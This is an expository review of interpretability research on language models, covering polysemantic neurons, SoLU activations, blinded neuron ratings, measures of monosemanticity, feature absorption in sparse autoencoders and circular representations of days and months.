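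A language model's training loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct next token. Bricken and colleagues use a small example to show that this loss can reward a polysemantic neuron. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't.

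If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when it fires and spreads its prediction evenly over the other three tokens when it doesn't. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens.

| Neuron fires on | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Loss on D | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | ln 4 | ln 4 | ln 4 | ln 4 | 1.39 |
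| A | 0 | ln 3 | ln 3 | ln 3 | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The neuron can only divide the four features into two groups, and an even division leaves less uncertainty on average than an uneven one. Training will therefore favour the neuron that mixes A and B, and the loss will fall.

Anthropic's team hoped to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models in which very few neurons are active at a time. Even when they allowed only one active neuron, single neurons still responded to several features. There is no superposition in this case, since the active neuron cannot share a feature with others. The team concluded that sparse activations alone would not produce a language model whose neurons each respond to one feature.

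The result depends on the type of loss. Suppose the model instead has to output four numbers, with a 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others, and the loss is the squared error. A neuron that fires only on A gives no error on A. On the other three features the best output is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which has an error of ⅔, so the average is ½. A neuron that fires on A and B gives outputs of (½, ½, 0, 0) or (0, 0, ½, ½), and the error is ½ every time. The average error is the same for both neurons, so the loss does not reward mixing features, but it cannot be used to detect mixing either. SAEs train on squared error, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues expected latents to be cleaner than neurons. However, an SAE with too low an L0 can still reduce its squared error by mixing features.

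Trained networks can also have equal error but very different neurons. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) trained small networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 artificial features from a compressed input of 64 numbers. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same squared error. At the highest rate, 503 features each had exactly one neuron that responded only to that feature, and another five had two. At low rates, many neurons each responded to a large share of the features.

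When some features were much rarer than others, the number of single-feature neurons kept rising well after the loss had levelled off, because rare features take a long time to learn and barely affect the loss. An agent that stopped training at the plateau would have had a more polysemantic network, with no sign of this in the loss. In another task, which required absolute values, networks with less polysemantic neurons had lower losses. So a low loss can go with more polysemanticity, less or neither, depending on the task.

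### Raters saw a difference that performance did not

Elhage and colleagues tested whether larger language models could also perform equally well while differing in how readable their neurons were. They replaced the standard activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output, with the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax function converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with the largest number getting the largest share. If four neurons have inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), SoLU gives about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a strong signal on one neuron passes almost unchanged. If the signal is spread evenly, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), SoLU shrinks it to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). SoLU therefore favors putting each feature on its own neuron, because it suppresses features that are spread over many.

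SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as standard models 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales each list of activations to a standard size, fixed this. The resulting models had up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Their losses, which ranged from 1.6 to 3, were mostly within about 0.01 of the standard models' losses. The two kinds of model showed no systematic difference on tests such as reading comprehension, trivia and arithmetic.

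The team then compared neurons by hand, drawing 60 at random from the standard model and 60 from the SoLU model at each of five model sizes. Three team members rated the neurons in random order without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically had one to two minutes and 20 text snippets in which it fired strongly, with the firings highlighted. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings.

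In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU and about 35% without. In the 64-layer model, the shares were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons in samples of 60, which could easily be chance. One rater accepted only about 20% of the neurons in the standard models, while the other two accepted about 40%, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore weak firings. All three accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

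Because the raters were blinded, bias toward their own invention is unlikely to explain the gap, which was consistent across four model sizes. An agent comparing the models by loss and test scores would have considered them equivalent and had no reason to look at the neurons.

But the raters also missed something, because they saw activations from before LayerNorm, which can restore what SoLU suppresses. For example, SoLU turns inputs of (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and 0.37 is roughly a tenth of the 3.8 in the earlier example. LayerNorm then produces (1, 1, −1, −1), while it turns (3.8, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), so later layers receive both signals at similar strength. Features spread over many neurons could therefore still affect the model's output, even though they hardly showed in the activations the raters saw.

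To check this, one team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially with body parts. Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm, particularly among weak activations. The check was informal and not blinded. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU might be making some features easier to read by hiding others.

In a note added to the paper later, they wrote that they had become more pessimistic about the rating. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made this seem less likely, at least once researchers optimize for strong activations that share one meaning. Human ratings of the examples that activate a neuron most strongly are also a proxy metric, and an agent could improve them without making the neurons less polysemantic.

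### What the strongest examples leave out

The choice of texts can also mislead a reader. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, can seem to encode a single, simple concept when they encode something far more complex. One cause is that common datasets cover only narrow slices of the sentences that English allows, so the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may all come from one small part of what it responds to. The same neuron can then seem to have different meanings in different datasets. Someone who used only one dataset could not tell from the examples that their simple, convincing explanation was incomplete.

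Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for weighted combinations of neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top-activating sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is a special unit in BERT. Vision models may differ somewhat. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in vision models often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

The other cause that Bolukbasi and colleagues give is the geometry of BERT's representation space. If similar sentences lie close together there, for example, the sentences farthest along any direction will tend to look alike, even if the direction as a whole has no single meaning.

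A reader can also miss a second meaning within a single dataset. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, found a neuron in GPT-2 small whose common behaviour outnumbered its rare one by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read 20 random examples of this neuron would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of the rare kind. Under the 80% rule in the SoLU study, a neuron would pass even if four of the 20 examples were unrelated to the rest.

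Bricken and colleagues changed their method because of this problem. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals from zero to the maximum, drew examples from all of them and scored each interval separately. The rater did not know whether a unit was a neuron or an SAE latent. Across 412 intervals from 162 units, the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent interval scored 12 out of 14. The explanations fitted weakly activated intervals less well than strongly activated ones, so some latents may still have other meanings at low activation.

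Even reading all of a neuron's examples reveals only what is common enough to appear in them. Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of all 512 neurons for Arabic script and found only one example. But their SAE had a latent for Arabic script, and the neuron most correlated with that latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. A reader could have seen that this neuron was polysemantic without learning that it responded to Arabic.

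### Measures of polysemanticity

Researchers have since tried to measure polysemanticity directly. Each measure requires some decision about what counts as one meaning.

Jermyn and colleagues could easily check whether a neuron in their toy networks responded to just one feature, because they had created the features themselves. They switched on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds with 3 to one feature, 1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.75. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. Like other checks on toy models, it does not carry over to real language models.

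Bricken and colleagues tested one hypothesis at a time in a real model, such as that a particular latent responds to Arabic script. They estimated how likely each token was to be Arabic script and compared this with the latent's activations. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the latent fired. The share was 25% among the weakest activations and 98% among the strongest. This test can reveal additional meanings without anyone having to name them, because the latent would also fire on text that isn't Arabic. But someone must first guess the main meaning, usually by reading examples, and be able to write a test for it. The team chose Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of encoding data as text) partly because these are easy to recognize from their characters. They thought most latents, such as one for fantasy games, would be difficult to test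 this way.

Foote's measure of polysemanticity needs no list of concepts. A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the products. Foote kept the products separate to show what in the input made the neuron fire, then grouped examples with similar products. One neuron's examples fell into six groups. The number of groups, or the distance between examples, measures how polysemantic the neuron is. This approach assumes that inputs which activate a neuron in similar ways also mean similar things to a person. The number of groups also depends on a cutoff that the researcher chooses. Foote used only examples that reached at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation, so the measure would still miss meanings that appear only at low activation.

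Foote also added a version of this measure to the training loss of an SAE for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The SAE got worse by the usual metrics, with reconstruction error rising from 0.33 to 0.55 and the share of latents active on each image rising from 2.4% to 9.1%. But the typical distance between a latent's examples fell from 0.21 to 0.08, and dead latents fell from 23.8% to 3.7%. An agent that tracked only reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected the change. The smaller distances are weak evidence in its favour, though, because the new term trained the SAE to reduce them. Foote had only a tentative impression that the latents had become easier to interpret.

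Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of neurons and latents in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They used five labelled datasets, including news articles in four categories and words labelled by part of speech. For each class, they listed the 80 neurons or latents with the highest average activation, then calculated what share of all the listed units appeared on every list. For four parts of speech, this overlap was about 38% for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, 18% for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and lower still for an SAE with about 65,000.

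A unit can appear on every list and still respond differently to each class, so they also compared the full distributions of its activations. Their separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a neuron's activation is always low for nouns, but low half the time and high half the time for verbs. An equal mix of the two distributions is low 75% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The average entropy of the separate distributions is 0.5 bits. The distance is the square root of the difference, about 0.56.

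Averaged over all units, the scores were:

| Dataset | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News categories | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Higher separability also went with more precise control. Fereidouni and colleagues partly suppressed the activations tied to one class and measured how much accuracy the model lost on that class relative to the others. This relative loss was larger when the model's units had higher separability, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was calculated across neurons and SAE latents together, so it may partly reflect other differences between the two.

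Both measures depend on the classes in the datasets. Anthropic's neuron for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean could get a good score on the news data, which has no class for any of these. A latent that tracks position in a sentence could appear on the list for every part of speech and count as polysemantic, although it represents one thing. The separability score also gives the maximum of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall in one class. With four equally common classes, a latent that fires on only two articles has a one-in-four chance of scoring 1 by luck. Latents in the wider SAE fire on average about a fifth as often as those in the narrower one, so some of the improvement with size may come from this rule.

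How SAEs compare with neurons also depends on which neurons researchers choose. Fereidouni and colleagues define a neuron as one coordinate of a layer's hidden state, which suggests the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that nothing in a transformer's design favours individual coordinates there. In MLP layers, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives more reason to expect those neurons to line up with features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing how a model produces its output. This does not make MLP neurons monosemantic, but an SAE's advantage could be smaller if researchers compared it with them.

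## Evidence from labelled tests: feature absorption

Researchers can discover that a latent has a second meaning by reading the text on which it fires. They need examples with known answers to find text on which it should have fired but didn't, because reading only the text on which it fires leaves those cases out.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, September 2024) tested whether SAEs have latents for properties such as "starts with S", and how reliably those latents fire. First letters suit this test because the labels are certain and Gemma 2 2B names them with high accuracy. The team found that such latents exist but fail to fire on seemingly arbitrary words, because more specific latents have taken over their role there. They named this feature absorption.

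### The first-letter test

The team gave Gemma a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the residual-stream activations on the new word, which was always a single token. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight and sums the results. They trained the probes on 80% of the words and tested them on the rest. Each probe's weights also form a direction, an estimate of how the model represents that letter.

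They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly.

They scored each latent as a classifier. Precision is the share of the tokens it fires on that really start with the letter. Recall is the share of the tokens starting with the letter that it fires on. The F1 score combines the two:

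$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A latent with perfect precision that misses 32% of the words, for example, has an F1 of 0.81.

No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with a high L0 had the reverse. On average, the best scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best value differed between letters, so the team warned against treating any L0 as optimal.

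The F1 scores revealed a problem but not its cause. Chanin and colleagues examined individual words that the probe classified correctly and the latent missed. An agent that had run the same F1 comparison could reasonably have attributed the problem to L0 and started tuning it instead.

### The word "short"

The paper's central example comes from an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short", where latent 1085 fired instead. Latent 1085 responds to variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

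Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally does.

To test whether the model used this contribution, the team set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE did not change the output. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the difference by more than 6, and no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

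The same result could also occur if latent 1085 only encoded which word this is and later layers retrieved the spelling from that. To test this, the team removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the experiment. The rest of the latent had no significant effect, so the model had been relying on the latent's "starts with S" component.

The second ablation is the strongest evidence in the paper that absorption hides something the model uses. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it supports absorption for only one latent in one SAE.

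### Why the training statistics improve

Suppose 5% of tokens start with S and 1% are "short". In an SAE with one latent for each feature, both latents fire on "short", which also starts with S. An absorbing SAE puts both directions into the "short" latent, and the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short".

| Token | Share of tokens | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
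| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "short" | 1% | 2 | 1 |
| Other words with S | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every token perfectly, so the only difference in the usual scores is that the absorbing SAE is sparser. Neither latent is dead. The density of the general latent falls from 5% to 4%, but only someone who already knows how many tokens start with S would find that odd. An agent comparing the two SAEs by reconstruction loss and L0 would choose the one with absorption.

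Later versions of the paper include a proof that training is rewarded for moving towards absorption gradually. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *w* the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length one. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Starts with S" | *s* − δ*w* | *s* |
| "Short" | *w* | *w* + δ*s* |

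On the token "short", the activations are *s* + *w*. The general latent gets a value of 1 − δ and the specific latent a value of 1, so the SAE rebuilds

$$(1-\delta)s + (w + \delta s) = s + w$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average sum of the latents' values, which the L1 penalty measures, is

$$0.01(2-\delta) + 0.04 = 0.06 - 0.01\,\delta$$

Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the penalty. L0 drops only at δ = 1, when the general latent stops firing. The encoder column also shows how a latent for S words can fail to fire on one S word, "short", by having a negative weight on whatever else distinguishes that word.

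In this proof, the decoder direction of the "short" latent gets longer as δ rises, although many SAEs fix that length at one. Fixing it weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it. The latent must then take a value of √2 ≈ 1.41 to rebuild "short" alone, so the average penalty falls from 0.06 to about 0.054 instead of 0.05. A more important limit, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, is that the proof compares only SAEs within this one family, so it doesn't establish that the best of all possible SAEs would absorb.

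Training does find such solutions in the paper's toy models. Chanin and colleagues created four features along perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 could occur only with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 combined both features' directions. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

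The gap was less clean when the strength of feature 0 varied:

| Feature 0 (general) | Feature 1 (specific) | General latent | Specific latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent always adds about 0.78 of feature 0, because its direction contains a fixed mixture of features 0 and 1. When feature 0 is stronger than that, the general latent fires weakly and supplies the rest. The team calls this partial absorption. It also occurred when feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5% of cases.

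Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active latents did not prevent absorption. In a toy model with 12 features, an SAE limited to an average of two active latents per input still showed it. Absorption frees one of the two active latents to represent another feature, which lowers the reconstruction loss. L0 stays constant, so an agent would again see only an improvement.

### Gaps that researchers had already seen

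Researchers already knew that latents become more specific as SAEs grow. Anthropic called this feature splitting in a 2023 study of a one-layer model, which found one latent for base64 text in an SAE with 512 latents, three in one with 4,096, and many more in one with 16,384. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and one mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it fired on base64 that encodes readable text.

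Splitting can leave latents that are easy to describe. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, which they don't consider a serious problem. A reader can use the two latents together or separately. Absorption instead turns "starts with S" into "starts with S, except for certain words", and the latent's own examples don't show which words those are. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes absorption as harder to measure than splitting.

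The 2023 study contains a case that looks much like absorption. Its latent for Arabic script, A/1/3450, did not fire on five random examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic latent, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. The team mentioned this while reporting a correlation of 0.74 between the first latent and Arabic script, and wrote that another latent's activity often explains such gaps. They treated it as cooperation between related latents and did not raise it as a concern.

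Nobody tested whether this case was absorption. Such a test would check whether A/1/3134 carried the general "Arabic script" direction and whether the model relied on that component, as the two ablations did for "short". Without those checks, the pattern could also be ordinary splitting, with one latent for the article and another for most other Arabic text. The team could see the gap only because they had an automatic test for Arabic characters, which identified where the latent should fire.

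Turner, Jermyn and Batson found a larger hint of absorption two months before the absorption paper, in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They measured how often latents from Claude 3 Sonnet fire when their concept is present. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to a concept, and kept those rated 9 or higher. The latents that Anthropic had earlier presented as representing brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most of these snippets. For instance, the brain-science latent did not fire anywhere in a passage on how nerve fibres fail to grow through scars.

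Some other latents filled the gaps. One fired near the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent did not. The team compared this with the family of Arabic latents but could not fully account for the missing cases. They considered that the SAE might have failed to capture some of the information in the model. This was hard to settle because the concepts were vague, and a reader can always decide that a latent means something slightly narrower than its label. That explanation is much less convincing when the concept is a word's first letter.

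### Measuring absorption

To find out how common absorption was, Chanin and colleagues turned their inspection of "short" into an automatic procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the single most useful latent and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that split latents such as those for "L" and "l" count together.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
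3. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each active latent would hurt the model's spelling.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than any other latent's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

The team set the thresholds by hand after looking at the data, and they report that the exact values matter little. For example, any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work equally well, since the absorbing latent for "short" had an effect above 6. But the procedure could only find what the team had already learned to recognize.

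Absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports highest average rates of about 0.35, which would mean that the main latents missed roughly a third of the words through absorption.

The team thought their rate was an underestimate because the metric leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. The metric also fails after layer 17 of Gemma. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, so removing latents at the original word has almost no effect.

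Karvonen and colleagues revised the metric for SAEBench, their suite of SAE tests, after manual inspection showed that in some SAEs most cases of absorption were partial, shared between several latents, or both. The first version would have missed these cases, so an SAE could have scored well because its absorption was of these kinds.

Their version replaces the ablation with a measure of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. For each word, it sums the contributions of the main latents and, separately, the positive contributions of all other latents. The score is the other latents' share of the combined total. If the main latent contributes 0.3 and two others contribute 0.4 and 0.3, the score is 0.7. The original metric would have scored this word 0 because the main latent fired. A word gets a score only if the probe classifies it correctly and the main latents contribute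 less than the model's own activations do.

The new metric works at every layer, but it no longer measures whether the model uses what the other latents contribute. Karvonen and colleagues also set the cut-offs so low that they exclude nothing, so a latent whose direction happens to overlap slightly with the probe's counts as absorbing. If the main latent contributes 0.9 and 30 unrelated latents contribute 0.003 each, the score is about 0.09 even though nothing has absorbed the feature. Small scores, or small differences between SAEs, are therefore weaker evidence than large ones.

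Chanin and colleagues had proposed similar changes themselves and think each version suits a different purpose. Counting partial absorption better measures the total amount of absorption, while requiring the main latent to be inactive is better for deciding whether that latent can be used as a classifier.

### Whether absorption is a defect

When the team posted a summary of their work online, a reader asked why they considered absorption pathological. If an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, it seems sensible to give latents to some specific features and leave the rest to a general one. "Starts with E, except 'elephant'" would then correctly describe the general latent, and the label people had given it would be wrong.

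The team replied that absorption makes SAEs confusing to use and makes it harder to trace how a model works. Because of absorption, a diagram of how the model spells needs a unit for "Europe" and one for every other word that has absorbed the letter, in addition to the single unit for "starts with E" that could otherwise have been enough.

The experiments also provide evidence against a shortage of latents as the cause of absorption. The SAE in the first toy model had exactly as many latents as features and still showed absorption. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, those with more latents showed more absorption.

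A better argument for the objection comes from theory. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a natural consequence of finding the best sparse description. A general feature and a specific one that always occurs with it do not form a stable solution. Absorption replaces them with two features that never occur together, "short" and "S but not 'short'", and this pair is stable. On this account, absorption is a form of feature splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others".

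This explains why SAEs absorb features, but it concerns the best description of the data. Researchers use SAEs to learn what a model represents, which can be different. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that an SAE's latents can differ from the list of features behind the data and still describe the model correctly, so a critic needs evidence about the model itself. That evidence exists for "short". The probe could detect "starts with S" in the model's activations on that word, and the second ablation showed that the model's answer depended on the probe's direction. Yet the SAE latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" did not activate.

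The gaps also affect attempts to control a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which first letter Gemma named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another. With the best SAEs, this changed Gemma's answers substantially on average, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others.

### Attempts to reduce it

In the proof, absorption requires the general latent's encoder to detect *s* − *w* while its decoder writes *s*, so one possible remedy is to force each latent to use the same direction for both. When the same researchers did this in follow-up toy experiments, absorption disappeared. This held even with ten features in nine dimensions, though the reconstruction was then no longer perfect. They had not yet tried this on a language model.

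Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch might also serve as a warning sign that needs no labels, but they caution that encoders and decoders can differ for other reasons. In the ultralow-density cluster, for example, the encoder vectors were nearly parallel while the decoder vectors looked random.

Matryoshka SAEs have produced the clearest improvement on real models. Their latents form nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. If a small group has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", its reconstruction gets worse when the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", so training favours absorption less.

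Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B and found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. At a given L0, however, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than several other designs. An agent that judged designs only by sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected them despite their better absorption scores.

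Other designs restrict which latents can fire together. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds each latent from two simpler units and lets it fire only when both are active. On Gemma 2 2B, this gave lower absorption scores than the baselines at L0 values from 8 to 64. The paper hypothesizes that the restriction is one reason.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) try to learn the hierarchy directly in *Tree SAE*. Earlier methods looked for hierarchical pairs in which the specific latent fires only when the general one does. Absorption breaks that pattern, because the "short" latent fires when "starts with S" does not. Tree SAEs add a condition on how the two latents contribute to the reconstruction. They were much better than existing SAEs at finding hierarchical pairs and performed competitively on several standard benchmarks.

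Theoretical work suggests that training an ordinary SAE more carefully won't be enough to prevent absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchical concepts create absorbing solutions that are partial minima, where adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. Training can settle at one of these minima even if a better solution exists.

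Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a related failure pays off. They use "absorption" for a case in which a general concept and its specific ones, such as fruit and apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction. With *k* specific concepts active at once, separate latents cost *k*λ, where λ is the penalty per active latent. A single shared latent costs λ plus the error from losing the differences, which is α² for each concept. The shared latent is cheaper when

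$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three concepts and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. In all 30 synthetic settings tested, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value. The result does not apply directly to "short", where the specific latent stays active and the general one stops firing. Papers use the same name for both failures, but a method that prevents one may not prevent the other.

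Most measurements of absorption still rely on first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, but any such test needs a concept that people can label and that the model represents well. Researchers have no reliable list, for example, of the cases in which a latent that seems to track deception should fire. Karvonen and colleagues saw quite different absorption results on the much smaller Pythia-160M, and suspect that it represents concepts such as spelling too weakly for the test to work.

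## Evidence from plotting groups of latents: circular features

Reading examples and running labelled tests both judge latents one at a time. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) plotted groups of latents together and found that GPT-2 small represents the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order. The months of the year and the years of the twentieth century also formed circles.

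The circular arrangement of the days of the week conflicts with the assumption that each feature lies along a single direction and varies only in strength. If the days lay along one line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be far apart although they are neighbours in the calendar. If each day had its own perpendicular direction, Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Friday. A circle keeps neighbouring days together but needs two coordinates. With Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone does not distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

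In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Olah replied that the team's earlier definition of a linear representation had mixed two claims, first that features are one-dimensional, and second that they combine by addition and grow by scaling. A circle contradicts only the first claim, and Olah thought the second mattered much more. He wrote that most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions. But an SAE latent has one direction, so no single latent can represent a circle.

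Researchers had found circular representations before. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, represent numbers as points on a circle when they generalize well. Michaud and Max Tegmark, another co-author, had worked on one of the papers that showed this. Adam Yedidia had also found that the vectors GPT-2 learns for token positions form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Engels and colleagues therefore knew what shape to look for, and they use circles as their example when describing how to inspect the plots.

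### Why the logs look normal

Suppose a model's activations lie on a circle of radius one, equally often at every angle. An SAE has latents pointing outwards at evenly spaced angles, and it rebuilds each point from the two nearest latents. If the encoder gives each latent its ideal value, the results are:

| Latents | Squared error | L0 | Average sum of values (L1) | Density of each latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
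| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.27 | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 1.05 | 25% |
| 24 | 0 | 2 | 1.01 | 8% |

No latent is dead, the reconstruction is perfect and L0 is low. Adding latents only lowers the penalty. A real encoder can't always produce the ideal values, but Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw the same pattern when they trained SAEs on a circle. As the SAEs covered the circle with more latents, each firing on a shorter arc (which the researchers call tiling), the total loss fell slightly.

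A latent from a tiled circle also looks sound when someone reads its examples. A latent that fires only on "Monday" has one clear meaning and could have perfect precision and recall, but its examples don't show that its direction lies between Sunday's and Tuesday's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports latents in Llama 3.1 8B that fire on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade. A reader could describe each of these latents correctly without learning that the model arranges the years along one curve.

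Tiling could also use up latents that an SAE needs for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this with two exponents. Feature frequencies fall with rank as *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on each curved feature falls with the number of latents *n* assigned to it as *n*^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with *N* latents finds grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

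With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn only about six times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned 3 million features. The loss would still fall smoothly, so a researcher watching it would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this regime. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, their SAEs did not tile the shape, and extra latents soon stopped helping. Points on the circles in GPT-2 also vary in distance from the centre, which is some reason to expect less tiling in practice.

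### How the plots revealed the circles

Engels and colleagues used an SAE to find groups of latents that might represent one feature together:

1. Group latents whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity.
2. Run the SAE on many tokens and set every latent outside one group to zero, so that the rebuilt activations contain only that group's contribution. Skip tokens on which none of the group's latents fires.
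3. Project the results onto their principal components, which are the directions along which the points vary most, in descending order.
4. Inspect the plots by eye or score them automatically.

The first step works only if the latents tile the circle closely enough that neighbours point in similar directions. If 24 latents cover the circle in the example above, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97 and end up in the same group. With only four latents, neighbours are perpendicular and the method would separate them. In a toy test with two circles in perpendicular planes and an SAE with 64 latents, the method recovered both circles almost exactly.

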